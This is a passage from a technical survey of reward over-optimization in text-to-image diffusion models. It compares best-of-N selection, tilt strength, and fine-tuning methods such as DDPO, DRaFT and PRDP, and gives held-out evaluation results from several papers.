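Best-of-N selection has no λ, but generating more candidates works much like raising λ, because the winner comes from higher in the base model's range of scores. The effect grows slowly with N. In tests on image diffusion models with up to 20 candidates, held-out scores mostly rose along with the target score. Selecting by an aesthetic score worked less well, leaving prompt fidelity unchanged or slightly lower in two studies of a non-diffusion generator.

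### What N is worth in λ

Suppose a user draws N images independently and keeps the one with the highest score. Let F(s) be the share of the base model's images that score below s. An image x wins if the other N − 1 images all score lower, which has probability F(r(x))^(N−1), and any of the N draws could be the winner. The distribution of winners is therefore

q_N(x) = N·F(r(x))^(N−1)·p(x)

and its KL divergence from the base model is log N + (N − 1)·E[log F(r(x))], averaged over winners. If no two images tie, F(r(x)) is spread evenly between 0 and 1 among base-model images and has density N·u^(N−1) among winners. The average of log u under that density is −1/N, so

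KL(q_N‖p) = log N − (N − 1)/N

The formula depends only on N, so it gives the same horizontal axis for every scorer, prompt and base model. It requires independent draws and no ties, but ties are common with some scorers. In *Flash-BoN* (Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model scored candidates from 1 to 10, and more than 80% of prompts ended with a tie for the top score. If a tenth of the images for a prompt get the top score, the KL divergence can't exceed log 10, or 2.3 nats, however many images the user draws.

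Converting N into λ also requires assuming that scores for a prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Measured in standard deviations, tilting then raises the mean score by λσ, and best-of-N raises it by the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. The table matches each N to the λ that gives the same increase, using σ = 0.5, the earlier estimate for ImageReward on SANA-1.6B. The last column gives the chance that N draws include at least one image of a kind that each draw has probability 0.001 of producing.

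| N | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in standard deviations | Equivalent λ for ImageReward | Chance of drawing the rare kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 2.1 | 0.4% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 3.5 | 1.6% |
| 20 | 2.05 | 1.87 | 3.7 | 2.0% |
| 195 | 4.28 | 2.74 | 5.5 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 6.5 | 63% |

Even a thousand images per prompt give a weaker tilt than the λ = 10 that FK steering nominally uses with ImageReward. Matching λ = 10 would take about two million images per prompt.

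Measured scores also grow slowly with N. Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*, generated 500 images for each of 200 prompts and computed the expected best score for every N up to 500. This score rose roughly in proportion to log N for ImageReward, CLIPScore and the LAION aesthetic predictor, so each equal gain required multiplying the number of images by the same factor.

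### Why selection curves turn late

Best-of-N can make an image at most N times as common as it is under the base model, because F is never greater than 1. An exponential tilt has no fixed cap. In the three-kind example, where exploits have probability 0.001 and the highest score, best-of-N returns an exploit whenever the draws include one. With four draws, that happens 0.4% of the time.

Mean true quality in the example peaks near N = 34 and falls back to its starting value only at about N = 360. The peak is 0.87, compared with 0.40 for the tilt. By N = 34, selection has removed nearly all the ordinary images while making exploits at most 34 times as common. The tilt at its peak makes exploits 66 times as common and still leaves 40% of the images ordinary. N and λ therefore aren't interchangeable, even though both move samples toward higher scores. An experiment that compared 4 candidates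 with 20 would cover only the rising part of the best-of-N curve.

### Four and twenty candidates on two diffusion models

In *NoiseTilt*, Hwang, Min and colleagues (2026) ran best-of-N as a baseline on two image diffusion models, FLUX and Z-Image. When the target was PickScore, they used 100 prompts from the "complex" category of T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark of prompts that combine several objects and attributes. VQAScore is the probability a question-answering model assigns to the image matching the prompt.

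| Base model | N | PickScore (target) | Held-out HPS v2 | Held-out ImageReward | Held-out VQAScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image | 1 | 0.2116 | 0.2561 | 0.657 | 0.839 |
| Z-Image | 4 | 0.2145 | 0.2627 | 0.779 | 0.840 |
| Z-Image | 20 | 0.2162 | 0.2654 | 0.752 | 0.830 |
| FLUX | 1 | 0.2054 | 0.2316 | 0.171 | 0.801 |
| FLUX | 4 | 0.2103 | 0.2463 | 0.427 | 0.777 |
| FLUX | 20 | 0.2146 | 0.2619 | 0.688 | 0.802 |

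On Z-Image, ImageReward fell from 0.779 to 0.752 between 4 and 20 candidates while PickScore kept rising. The drop of 0.027 is too small to be evidence of over-optimization. Hwang and colleagues give no error bars, but if each average covers one selected image per prompt, and ImageReward varies among images for one prompt by 0.5 to 0.8 points, as it seems to on SANA-1.6B and Stable Diffusion 1.5, the standard error of the difference is between 0.07 and 0.11. HPS v2 rose over the same interval, and on FLUX ImageReward rose by 0.26.

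Results from the other baselines on Z-Image are inconclusive. ImageReward also fell for two gradient methods that finish with best-of-N selection, but rose for three methods that select images during denoising.

These runs cover a narrow range of tilt. The PickScore gains from four candidates imply a standard deviation of about 0.3 points on the large scale for Z-Image and 0.5 for FLUX. Choosing the best of twenty candidates is then equivalent to a λ of roughly 7 for Z-Image and 4 for FLUX, while DAS used a λ of 100.

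Hwang and colleagues targeted the LAION aesthetic predictor, using 45 prompts naming animals. On FLUX, the aesthetic score rose from 6.03 to 6.47 with 4 candidates and to 6.73 with 20. ImageReward fell from 1.05 to 0.96 with 4 candidates but rose to 1.14 with 20, which shows how much an average over 45 prompts can vary.

### Selecting at every step

A user can also apply best-of-N within a run, by drawing several candidates for each denoising step and keeping the one whose predicted final image scores highest. Picking the best of 20 finished images moves the result by 2.05 nats. Picking the best of 20 at each of 25 steps moves the whole denoising path by 25 × 2.05, or about 51 nats, and the finished image can move by up to that much.

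When Hwang and colleagues tested this method, SVDD, on FLUX with the aesthetic target, it scored higher on the target than ordinary best-of-N for the same number of network evaluations. As the number of candidates per step increased from 4 to 20, the aesthetic score rose from 6.53 to 7.14, while ImageReward fell from 1.12 to 1.03 and VQAScore from 0.965 to 0.951. PickScore stayed level. With 45 prompts, these declines are only weak evidence of over-optimization, but they occur where the calculation gives a much stronger tilt.

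Their own method, NTRK, goes further with a single image. At each step, it replaces part of the fresh random noise with the aesthetic predictor's gradient, processed so that its statistics resemble those of random noise. A setting ρ between 0 and 1 controls the mixture. Hwang and colleagues roughly estimate, treating the score as linear around each step, that ρ = 0.01 is equivalent to picking the best of 26 candidates at every step, and ρ = 0.1 to the best of about 10¹⁴. They varied ρ on FLUX with the same 45 prompts.

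| Method on FLUX | Aesthetic (target) | Held-out PickScore | Held-out HPS v2 | Held-out ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.03 | 0.2144 | 0.2759 | 1.05 |
| Best-of-20 | 6.73 | 0.2197 | 0.2890 | 1.14 |
| NTRK, ρ = 0.01 | 6.51 | 0.2205 | 0.2979 | 1.28 |
| NTRK, ρ = 0.2 | 7.33 | 0.2204 | 0.2976 | 1.34 |
| NTRK, ρ = 0.3 | 7.45 | 0.2200 | 0.2928 | 1.26 |
| NTRK, ρ = 0.5 | 7.59 | 0.2177 | 0.2916 | 1.16 |
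| NTRK, ρ = 1 | 7.76 | 0.2142 | 0.2789 | 0.96 |

This is a full Goodhart curve. Above ρ = 0.2, the target score keeps rising while all three held-out scores fall at every step, so chance is an unlikely explanation despite the small prompt set. At ρ = 1, PickScore and ImageReward are slightly below the base model's. Part of the decline may come from the sampler, which adds no fresh noise at ρ = 1. Best-of-20 reaches an aesthetic score of only 6.73, well below the scores at which the decline appears here.

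### DAS with up to 128 particles

Kim and colleagues compared DAS with best-of-N and with a plain particle sampler that uses neither gradients nor tempering. They ran each method on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with particle counts doubling from 1 to 128, using PickScore as the target and holding out HPS v2. Both scores rose as DAS received more particles, and DAS stayed ahead of the other two methods on both. Best-of-N improved little beyond a certain budget, as the normal approximation predicts, since going from 64 to 128 images raises the expected best score by only about a quarter of a standard deviation.

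Since extra particles at a fixed λ don't strengthen the tilt, the rise in HPS v2 suggests that sampling error limited quality when there were few particles. The result doesn't show what a higher λ would do. HPS v2 is also a weak check on PickScore, because both use a CLIP backbone, and this test didn't include ImageReward.

### Changing the scorer that selects

Two studies held the search fixed and changed only the scorer. Both used Infinity-2B, which is a visual autoregressive model rather than a diffusion model. It builds an image in 13 passes from coarse to fine, and later passes can't revise what earlier ones produced. The best-of-N formula still applies, because selection among finished images doesn't depend on how the generator made them. But the candidates may contain a given flaw at a quite different rate than a diffusion model's would.

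*TTS-VAR* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2025) starts with 8N partial images and reduces them to N during generation. It clusters the images early to keep different layouts, and later resamples them with weights exp(λ·r), where λ = 10. This is a stronger search than plain best-of-N. The aesthetic scorer was Aesthetic V2.5, a different model from the LAION predictor.

| Scorer used to select | N | Aesthetic V2.5 | ImageReward | GenEval |
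|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.581 | 1.13 | 0.695 |
| Aesthetic V2.5 | 2 | 0.600 | 1.12 | 0.697 |
| Aesthetic V2.5 | 4 | 0.611 | 1.12 | 0.684 |
| HPS v2 | 4 | 0.584 | 1.28 | 0.726 |
| ImageReward | 4 | 0.582 | 1.46 | 0.744 |

At N = 4, selecting by the aesthetic score gave a GenEval result six percentage points lower than selecting by ImageReward. It was only one point lower than the unselected model's result, about what chance could produce with GenEval's 553 prompts. The aesthetic search therefore clearly missed an improvement in prompt fidelity and may have slightly reduced it.

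Riise and colleagues used plain best-of-N with far more candidates, selecting one image from 195 for each T2I-CompBench++ prompt, and graded the results with the benchmark's automatic checks. The ensemble averages the rankings of the aesthetic predictor, CLIPScore and ImageReward. LLaVA-OneVision is a vision-language model with seven billion parameters. The table's first row gives the unselected model's scores out of 100, and the other rows give changes from those scores in points.

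| Scorer used to select | Colour | Shape | Texture | Spatial | Counting | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (score out of 100) | 75 | 47 | 61 | 26 | 54 | 39 |
| LAION aesthetic | −1 | 0 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| CLIPScore | +4 | +7 | +9 | 0 | +4 | +1 |
| ImageReward | +9 | +15 | +13 | +1 | +7 | +2 |
| Ensemble | +6 | +11 | +9 | +3 | +7 | +1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | +7 | +13 | +11 | +10 | +8 | +2 |

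Selecting by the aesthetic predictor improved none of the scores in the table, although the other rows show that the candidates included better images. ImageReward was the best selector for colour, shape and texture, but it barely helped with spatial relations, where selecting by LLaVA-OneVision gained ten points. Selecting by ImageReward and measuring only spatial accuracy would therefore produce an almost flat curve and hide large improvements elsewhere.

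They also varied N on DrawBench, a set of 200 prompts. As N went from 1 to 54, 195 and 390, selecting by the aesthetic predictor raised the aesthetic score from 6.06 to 6.92, 7.08 and 7.19. CLIPScore fell from 0.71 to 0.68, 0.68 and 0.67, and ImageReward from 0.94 to 0.88, 0.88 and 0.87. These losses are small, and most of each occurred by N = 54. Selecting by ImageReward instead raised ImageReward to 1.52 without lowering CLIPScore or the aesthetic score.

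A decline this early can happen without rare exploits. If attractive images for a prompt tend to leave out one of the requested objects, aesthetic score and prompt fidelity are negatively correlated before any tilt, so even a weak tilt lowers fidelity.

In the third study, Rawal and colleagues made still images with a video diffusion model, the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1. Their method, Flash-BoN, generates many drafts with little compute each, selects one and finishes it at full quality. With ImageReward as the selector, the chosen image's ImageReward score rose from 0.331 to about 1.22 within the first batch of candidates, then stayed flat for the rest of a 300-second budget. Selecting by HPS v3 raised ImageReward only to about 0.65, and selecting by VQAScore only to about 0.59.

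Rawal and colleagues read the jump and plateau as over-optimization, and suggest that ImageReward gives nearly identical scores to all later candidates. The curve doesn't establish either point. A flat best score means only that later candidates scored no higher, and they could have scored much lower. Evidence of over-optimization would also need a separate measure that falls, and the curve has none. They also report that ImageReward improved by 270% when it was the selector, compared with 40% for HPS v3, but ImageReward's zero point is arbitrary, so percentage changes in it mean little.

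The plateau is still odd. If scores were normally distributed, a gain of 0.89 from eight candidates would imply a further gain of about 0.2 from going from eight to 16. ImageReward also has no general ceiling at 1.22, since it rose from 1.41 to 1.52 on Infinity-2B between 54 and 390 candidates. Example images are better evidence of over-optimization, because those selected using ImageReward drift toward one style whatever the prompt, but there are only a handful of them and they are not a measurement.

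### Trading N against λ

Chen and colleagues also varied λ at two values of N, with ImageReward as the target, so their results show how much change in λ is equivalent to a given change in N. Each cell gives the ImageReward score, then the GenEval score.

| λ | N = 2 | N = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.25, 0.707 | 1.36, 0.731 |
| 1 | 1.35, 0.722 | 1.41, 0.742 |
| 5 | 1.40, 0.736 | 1.45, 0.747 |
| 10 | 1.41, 0.740 | 1.46, 0.744 |

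Four candidates at λ = 1 gave almost the same two scores as two candidates at λ = 10, so in this range doubling N had about the same effect as increasing λ tenfold. This equivalence can't hold at very large λ, where the best candidate already takes all the weight. At N = 4, GenEval fell by 0.003 between λ = 5 and λ = 10, which is well within chance.

A best-of-N sweep can therefore replace a sweep of λ at the weak end. It shows whether the target score and the check move together among images that the base model makes fairly often. It gives almost no information about λ = 100 on PickScore or λ = 1,000 on ImageReward, because matching tilts that strong would take an impractical number of finished images. A particle sweep at fixed λ measures how well the sampler approximates one tilted distribution. To find where a stronger tilt begins to do harm, an experimenter would first add particles at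 one λ until the held-out scores stopped changing, then repeat this at higher values of λ.

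## Goodhart curves from fine-tuning in the style of DDPO and DRaFT

Fine-tuning can push an image model much further toward high scores than selection can, because each round of training starts where the last one ended. DDPO and DRaFT have no KL term, so how far they push the model depends on how much they train it. After enough training on the aesthetic score, each method produced nearly identical pictures. Two later studies added a penalty for diverging from the base model and varied its weight. In one, with a heavy penalty, the aesthetic score rose and two held-out scores did not fall. In the other, a weight that worked for SDXL made Stable Diffusion 1.4 break down.

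### How DDPO and DRaFT change the weights

The network's weights θ determine the mean μ of each random denoising step, while the variance σₜ² is fixed. DDPO generates a batch of images, scores them, and estimates the gradient of the expected score as the average over runs of

r(x₀)·Σₜ ∇log p_θ(xₜ₋₁|xₜ), where ∇log p_θ(xₜ₋₁|xₜ) = (xₜ₋₁ − μ)·∇μ/σₜ²

The difference xₜ₋₁ − μ is the random noise the sampler added, so the update moves the predicted means toward the noise from high-scoring runs. DDPO first subtracts the average score for the prompt and divides by the standard deviation, so below-average runs push the means away from their noise.

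Black and colleagues tested two versions of DDPO, and the more efficient one reuses each batch for several updates. It weights the term for each denoising step by the ratio of the new model's probability for that step to the old model's, and clips the ratio to keep the new model close to the one that made the batch. This limits how far the model moves in each round, but only relative to the model at the start of that round, so over many rounds it can drift any distance from the base model.

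DRaFT backpropagates the scorer's gradient through the sampler and trains only a small add-on called LoRA. The adapted layer computes Wx + BAx instead of the base model's Wx, where W is frozen and B and A are trainable low-rank matrices.

Sending the gradient back through all 50 denoising steps raised the score, but using only the last few steps worked better. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* suggests that gradients exploding over the long chain of steps may be the reason. Using only the last step gave the most reward for the computation used, and aesthetic scores got worse when the gradient went back through more than about ten steps. The same LoRA weights act at every step, so an update computed at the last step still affects all the others. DRaFT raised the aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO, which reached 7.4 after 50,000 scored images.

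### Training length as tilt strength

By the collapse lemma of Jena and colleagues, the best possible distribution without a KL term contains only the top-scoring image, so nothing in the objective stops optimization short of that collapse. The score's units also matter little, because DDPO divides them out and DRaFT's optimizer, Adam, rescales its gradients to much the same effect. How far optimization goes therefore depends mainly on the number of training steps and the learning rate.

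In an idealized case, this dial is the same as λ. Suppose each round of training multiplies every image's probability by exp(η·r) and renormalizes, where η is a small constant. After k rounds, the distribution is

p(x)·exp(kη·r(x))/Z

which is the tilted distribution with λ = kη. In the three-kind example, with η = 0.05, mean true quality would peak after about 50 rounds and return to its starting value after about 75. Stopping early would then be equivalent to choosing a smaller λ.

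Reward-weighted regression, an older method that Black and colleagues used as a baseline, comes close to this idealized case. It generates images, weights each one by the exponential of its score, and trains the model on the weighted set. If the model fitted the weighted images perfectly, each round would add another tilt, even though the exponent in the weights never changed.

Real fine-tuning follows this path only loosely, partly because all prompts share one set of weights. A DRaFT model trained on 45 animal names also applied its new style to other subjects, and DDPO's changes spread to animals and objects outside its training set. An exploit learned on a few prompts can therefore affect prompts that never appeared in training.

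Sharing weights across prompts can also help. Black and colleagues trained a model on prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike", which the base model never got right. LLaVA, a vision-language model, described each image, and the reward measured how well the description matched the prompt. The model improved on such prompts by transferring what it had learned from easier ones. Tilting the base model's distribution for the dolphin prompt alone would have done little, because that distribution contained almost no correct images. Nearly all the images also became more like cartoons, although the reward wasn't designed to favor that style. Black and colleagues suggest that the base model's training data mostly showed such scenes as illustrations, or that LLaVA recognizes simple drawings more easily.

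### The collapse on the aesthetic score

DDPO and DRaFT both used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the names of 45 common animals for their aesthetic experiments. Fine-tuning with DDPO shifted the model's outputs from naturalistic photographs to drawings. Black and colleagues left the study of over-optimization to later work. In the DRaFT experiments, the images improved at first, but with further training they converged on very similar high-scoring pictures.

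In *PRDP*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran DDPO for longer on the same 45 prompts, for 250 rounds of 512 scored images. The resulting model ignored the prompt and drew similar images for every animal. This is to be expected when the scorer never receives the prompt, because the same image gets the top score every time. A scorer that receives the prompt can still cause collapse within one prompt, but it provides some incentive to draw different images for different prompts.

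DDPO can also fail in a way that can be mistaken for over-optimization. Deng and colleagues trained it on more than 100,000 prompts, with HPS v2 or PickScore as the target. The table compares its target scores with those of their own method, PRDP, and gives PickScore on its small scale.

| Training prompts | Test prompts | Target | Base model | DDPO | PRDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 animal paintings | the same | HPS v2 | 0.2855 | 0.3398 | 0.3471 |
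| 45 animal paintings | the same | PickScore | 0.2179 | 0.2664 | 0.2700 |
| over 100,000 | 500 of the same | HPS v2 | 0.2685 | 0.2464 | 0.3175 |
| over 100,000 | 500 of the same | PickScore | 0.2092 | 0.2032 | 0.2424 |
| over 100,000 | 800 unseen photo prompts | HPS v2 | 0.2750 | 0.2093 | 0.3159 |
| over 100,000 | 800 unseen photo prompts | PickScore | 0.2172 | 0.1780 | 0.2387 |

On the large prompt set, DDPO produced irrelevant images and sometimes plain noise, and its target score fell below the base model's. Over-optimization would have raised the target score, so the optimizer must have failed. Deng and colleagues attribute the failure to DDPO's use of per-prompt average scores. With 512 prompts per round for 1,000 rounds, each prompt appeared only about five times, too few to estimate its average. DDPO also became unstable in the 45-prompt experiment when they removed the per-prompt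 averages.

### Changing the scorer instead of the strength

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, asked whether a better scorer would reduce the damage. They first built a test of prompt fidelity from 550 prompts, with 50 Stable Diffusion 2.1 images per prompt. Three people judged whether each of the 27,500 images matched its prompt, and 42% matched by majority vote.

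They then measured how well each scorer separated matching images from non-matching ones. The table gives the probability that a matching image scores higher than a non-matching one for the same prompt, averaged over prompts; guessing would give 0.50.

| Scorer | Varied prompts | Counting ("three deer") | Two objects ("a cat and a dog") |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
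| ImageReward | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| PickScore | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| TextNorm | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

Some prompts are much worse than the average. On the prompt for six airplanes, ImageReward scored a matching image above a non-matching one only 14% of the time. Each prompt's value comes from only 50 images, so it is noisy, but if a scorer really ranked images this way, even a light tilt toward its score would reduce accuracy, because the covariance between score and accuracy would already be negative in the base model. The Goodhart curve for that prompt would then have no rising part.

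TextNorm is the scorer that Kim, Jeong and colleagues propose. For a prompt c₀, it collects similar prompts with different meanings, c₁ to c_m, such as "three dogs" for "two dogs". A language model can write them. It then computes

exp(r(c₀, x)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(r(cⱼ, x)/τ)

where the sum runs over c₀ and all the alternatives, and τ is a temperature. The published results average this quantity over ImageReward and PickScore, in some cases with a penalty when the two disagree.

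The ratio cancels anything that raises an image's score equally for every prompt. If saturated colours add b to every score, exp(b/τ) appears in both the numerator and the denominator. The new score also can't exceed 1, so an image that already fits its prompt far better than the alternatives can gain little more. Performance depends heavily on the choice of alternative prompts. PickScore alone averaged 0.764 over the whole test. Normalizing it with random prompts lowered that to 0.641, while prompts from a language model raised it to 0.780. Adding the second scorer brought it to 0.822.

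The fine-tuning experiments used 30 prompts from the test. In one set, the researchers generated 100 images per prompt and trained on the ten with the highest scores, weighted by score. In the other, they ran DDPO for up to 500 rounds. Their sample images from models tuned too far on CLIP, BLIP-2, ImageReward or PickScore have missing or extra objects, wrong counts and lower realism. Three people judged 60 sets of four images per model. After training with the first method, models tuned with TextNorm won about twice as many comparisons on prompt fidelity as those tuned with ImageReward or PickScore, at similar image quality.

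With DDPO, TextNorm's lead in prompt fidelity was larger, but its image quality was worse. Kim, Jeong and colleagues suspect this is because they tuned TextNorm on labels that mostly concerned fidelity. The cancellation may also have contributed, since a feature that improves images regardless of the prompt doesn't raise TextNorm's score. If so, fine-tuning with TextNorm reduced over-optimization at the expense of fidelity but introduced over-optimization at the expense of image quality.

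These results compare different scorers but not different strengths of optimization. For each scorer, the researchers kept the earliest checkpoint at which the most images beat the base model's on that scorer. In the simpler kind of training, they also tried five KL coefficients from 0 to 1, but published results only for the best one. The human votes therefore show that the choice of scorer matters at one stopping point, but they don't show when further training starts to do harm.

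### PRDP and the KL coefficient

PRDP has a KL coefficient in its objective, so it can vary α while the amount of training stays fixed. It starts from the tilted distribution, applied to whole denoising runs. For the ideal fine-tuned model, every run ending in image x₀ satisfies

log(p_θ(run)/p(run)) = r(x₀)/α − log Z

where p is the base model. Computing Z is impractical, but it is the same for any two runs a and b with the same prompt, so subtracting one equation from the other removes it:

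log(p_θ(a)/p(a)) − log(p_θ(b)/p(b)) = (r(a) − r(b))/α

PRDP generates several images per prompt and adjusts the weights to reduce the average squared difference between the two sides over all pairs. As in DDPO, clipping limits how far the model moves in each round. Without clipping, the images soon turned to noise.

For the sweep, Deng and colleagues used the aesthetic predictor as the target and the 45 animal names as prompts. They held out HPS v2 and PickScore and averaged all three scores over 64 images per prompt. With a coefficient of 0.1, PRDP collapsed as DDPO had, producing similar images for every animal, but its aesthetic score was even higher. The held-out scores recovered as the coefficient rose. At 10, the aesthetic score was still well above the base model's, and both held-out scores were at least as high as the base model's.

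This is a Goodhart curve for a single method and target, and it has the shape that the mathematics predicts. However, a coefficient of 10 is a weaker penalty than it may seem, because it isn't the α of the formula. The formula sums the log-probability ratios of all 50 denoising steps, but the published code averages them. That alone makes a coefficient of 10 equivalent to α = 0.2, or λ = 5, and a coefficient of 0.1 equivalent to λ = 500. The tilt would be even stronger if the code also averages over the numbers in each latent, but that calculation is outside the published function.

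Training may also have stopped well short of the target distribution, in which case the weakly penalized model collapsed before it had moved as far as λ = 500 implies. A heavier penalty prevented the collapse over 250 rounds, but this doesn't establish that λ = 5 is safe in general. With one-word prompts, the held-out scores also mostly measure whether the image still shows the right animal.

PRDP's best-known results used almost no penalty. The coefficient was 0.00003 for the 45 animal paintings and 0.000003 for the runs on more than 100,000 prompts. Even allowing for the small scales of HPS v2 and PickScore, both are far weaker than the coefficient of 10 that protected the aesthetic run. The high scores in the table therefore come from nearly unrestrained optimization, and no held-out scores are listed for those models.

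### Fine-tuning toward a fixed tilt

A different correction stops repeated reweighting from building up an ever stronger tilt. Denker, Padhy and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Importance Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models*, generate images with the current model, accept some of them at random, train on the accepted ones with the ordinary denoising loss, and repeat. The chance of acceptance depends on the weight

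exp(r(x)/α)·p(x)/p_current(x)

The second factor lowers the weight of images that training has already made more common. Once the current model matches the tilted distribution, the two factors cancel and every image has the same weight, so further rounds change nothing. Reward-weighted regression lacks the second factor, so its tilt keeps growing with each round.

The probabilities of finished images are too hard to compute, so the method uses the probabilities of whole denoising runs instead. Denker and colleagues proved that each exact iteration lowers the free energy, KL(q‖p) − E_q[r]/α, which is the objective J from the first section divided by −α. The method doesn't need the scorer's gradient, and it saves memory by not backpropagating through the sampler.

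They tested it on handwritten digits, on sharpening low-resolution images and on Stable Diffusion with a learned reward. The digits are useful because the correct tilt strength is known. If the reward is the logarithm of a classifier's probability that x shows the digit c, the target becomes

p(x)·P(c|x)^(1/α)/Z

If the classifier is accurate, Bayes' rule implies that setting α = 1 gives exactly the distribution of images of that digit. A smaller α counts the classifier's evidence more than once and favours the digits it classifies most confidently. PickScore and the aesthetic predictor have no such reference point, so choosing λ is a matter of judgment.

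Denker and colleagues also point out that fine-tuned models start from ordinary noise, whereas sampling exactly from the tilted distribution would mean more often using the starting noises that lead to better images. They cite a proof that this difference shrinks exponentially as the diffusion process runs longer, so ordinary noise is a reasonable approximation. PRDP has the same limitation, because its ideal equation can hold exactly only if the starting noise does not affect the expected exponential reward.

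### Eight coefficients on two base models

Jena and colleagues added a penalty to DRaFT and trained a separate model for each of eight penalty coefficients: 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50. They repeated this for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL, with PickScore and HPS v2 as targets, using 50,000 prompts from Pick-a-Pic. Each run took four hours on eight H100 processors, so the full grid of 32 models would have needed about 1,000 processor-hours.

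Judged by eye, SDXL's images were best at a coefficient of about 10, and lower values didn't improve them. Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at values where SDXL did well. Its images looked best at 0.1, the lowest value tested, so an even lower one might have been better.

This failure is surprising because a larger α should keep a model closer to its base. With perfect training, Stable Diffusion 1.4 would have moved closer to its base as α increased, so its breakdown must have come from the training process. Every run used the same constant learning rate with no warm-up, which may not have suited a heavy penalty on the smaller model. In any case, the breakdown doesn't show where over-optimization begins.

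Their coefficient also can't be converted into λ. They minimized

−r(x₀) + α·Σₜ‖ε_θ(xₜ) − ε_base(xₜ)‖²

where each ε is a model's noise estimate. The exact KL divergence between two noisy denoising steps multiplies each squared difference by a factor that depends on the step, and this loss omits those factors. The researchers also computed gradients through only the last step. Their α of 10 and PRDP's coefficient of 10 therefore have nothing in common but the number.

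Jena and colleagues plotted the target score against several measures of how far the tuned model's range of images had moved from the base model's. They generated 50 images for each of 40 complex prompts and extracted features with an image-recognition network. The measures included FID, which compares the means and covariances of two sets of features, and recall, the share of the base model's range that the tuned model still covers.

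Both measures penalize any change of style, even if the images are as varied as before. The team therefore added a spectral distance, which ignores shifts and rotations and compares only the eigenvalues of the two covariance matrices. These eigenvalues describe how widely the features spread in their main directions. The base model has a perfect result on all these measures by definition, so the curves show how much variety is lost as the score rises, but not when the images become worse.

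CLIP similarity between prompt and image provides a separate check. DRaFT without a penalty consistently scored below the base model on it, even though PickScore or HPS v2 had risen. By this measure, over-optimization reduced prompt fidelity. The drop was partly due to style, as the tuned models made cartoon-like images even when the prompt asked for a photo. However, CLIP similarity varied little with the penalty's strength, so the sweep doesn't show where the decline begins.

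### Dials that work after training

Because α is set before training, each point on a curve requires its own training run. The DRaFT paper describes a method that can produce a whole curve from one run. It multiplies the trained LoRA weights by a number m between 0 and 1, so that each layer computes Wx + m·BAx. Setting m = 0 gives the base model and m = 1 gives the fully tuned model, and the images changed smoothly in between. In the paper's tests, this scaling reduced over-fitting to the reward better than a KL penalty or early stopping did.

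Jena and colleagues offer an explanation. Suppose training has reached a minimum of the loss, and the loss is a quadratic bowl around that minimum that extends all the way to the base model. Adding a penalty for distance from the base model, with weight a and measured by the curvature of the same bowl, moves the minimum to

θ = θ_base + θ_LoRA/(1 + a)

So m = 1/(1 + a), and halving the LoRA weights is equivalent to a penalty with a = 1. The derivation's assumptions are doubtful for DRaFT. An unpenalized run usually stops while the score is still rising, so it hasn't reached a minimum, and a collapsed model may be far outside any region where a quadratic approximation holds. The derivation makes it plausible that scaling the LoRA weights acts like a penalty, but it can't be used to convert m into λ.

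LoRA scaling weakens the tuning equally at every denoising step. Jena and colleagues argue that this is wasteful, because early steps settle the composition and later steps add detail. They demonstrate this with a one-dimensional mixture of two clusters. From a very noisy state, sampling can still reach either cluster, but from a nearly clean state it almost always ends in the closer one.

Their alternative, annealed importance guidance, runs both models at every step and mixes their predictions. The base model's share starts at 1 and falls to 0 according to

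γ = 1 − uᵖ

where u is the fraction of the run completed. The power p is the dial, and higher values keep the base model in control for longer.

| Fraction of the run completed | Base model's share, p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 94% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 97% |
| 75% | 25% | 44% | 76% |

The experiments used seven values of p from 1 to 5. With PickScore as the target, annealed guidance gave more diversity at a given target score than either the KL penalty or LoRA scaling, on both base models. With HPS v2, its lead was smaller. LoRA scaling did better than the KL penalty for PickScore but worse for HPS v2. It also looked competitive on FID but did poorly on recall, especially on SDXL, so the ranking of methods depends heavily on the measure of diversity.

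Annealed guidance achieved higher CLIP similarity than LoRA scaling for general prompts, anime, concept art and paintings, but not for photos, where it kept more of the tuned model's cartoon-like style. People also preferred images from annealed guidance to those from unpenalized DRaFT for quality and diversity.

*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* reports an experiment that suggests what this approach gives up. Sampling began with the base model, and the LoRA weights were switched on only for the last 50, 30, 10 or 2 steps. This amounts to annealed guidance with a sudden switch instead of a gradual one. The images showed that the tuned model makes important changes early in sampling as well as late. Using the base model for the early steps therefore preserves varied compositions but loses some of what the model learned in fine-tuning.

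That loss matters most for prompt fidelity. Annealed guidance assumes that each composition the base model starts has a high-scoring image close by. Jena and colleagues consider this reasonable for style changes, but not for the number or positions of objects, which the early steps largely fix. In their tests, the method greatly improved image quality but didn't significantly improve prompt fidelity.

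## Sampling and fine-tuning compared on the same axes

The curves for DDPO, DRaFT and PRDP show that fine-tuned models can over-optimize, but they don't show whether a sampler would do better at the same target score. Two papers compare sampling and fine-tuning on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and in both, the sampler DAS had better held-out scores and more varied images than DDPO and models tuned with the scorer's gradient. The second paper also presents a fine-tuned model with a higher aesthetic score than DAS and no loss of held-out ImageReward, so fine-tuning alone can't explain over-optimization.

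### The plots in the DAS paper

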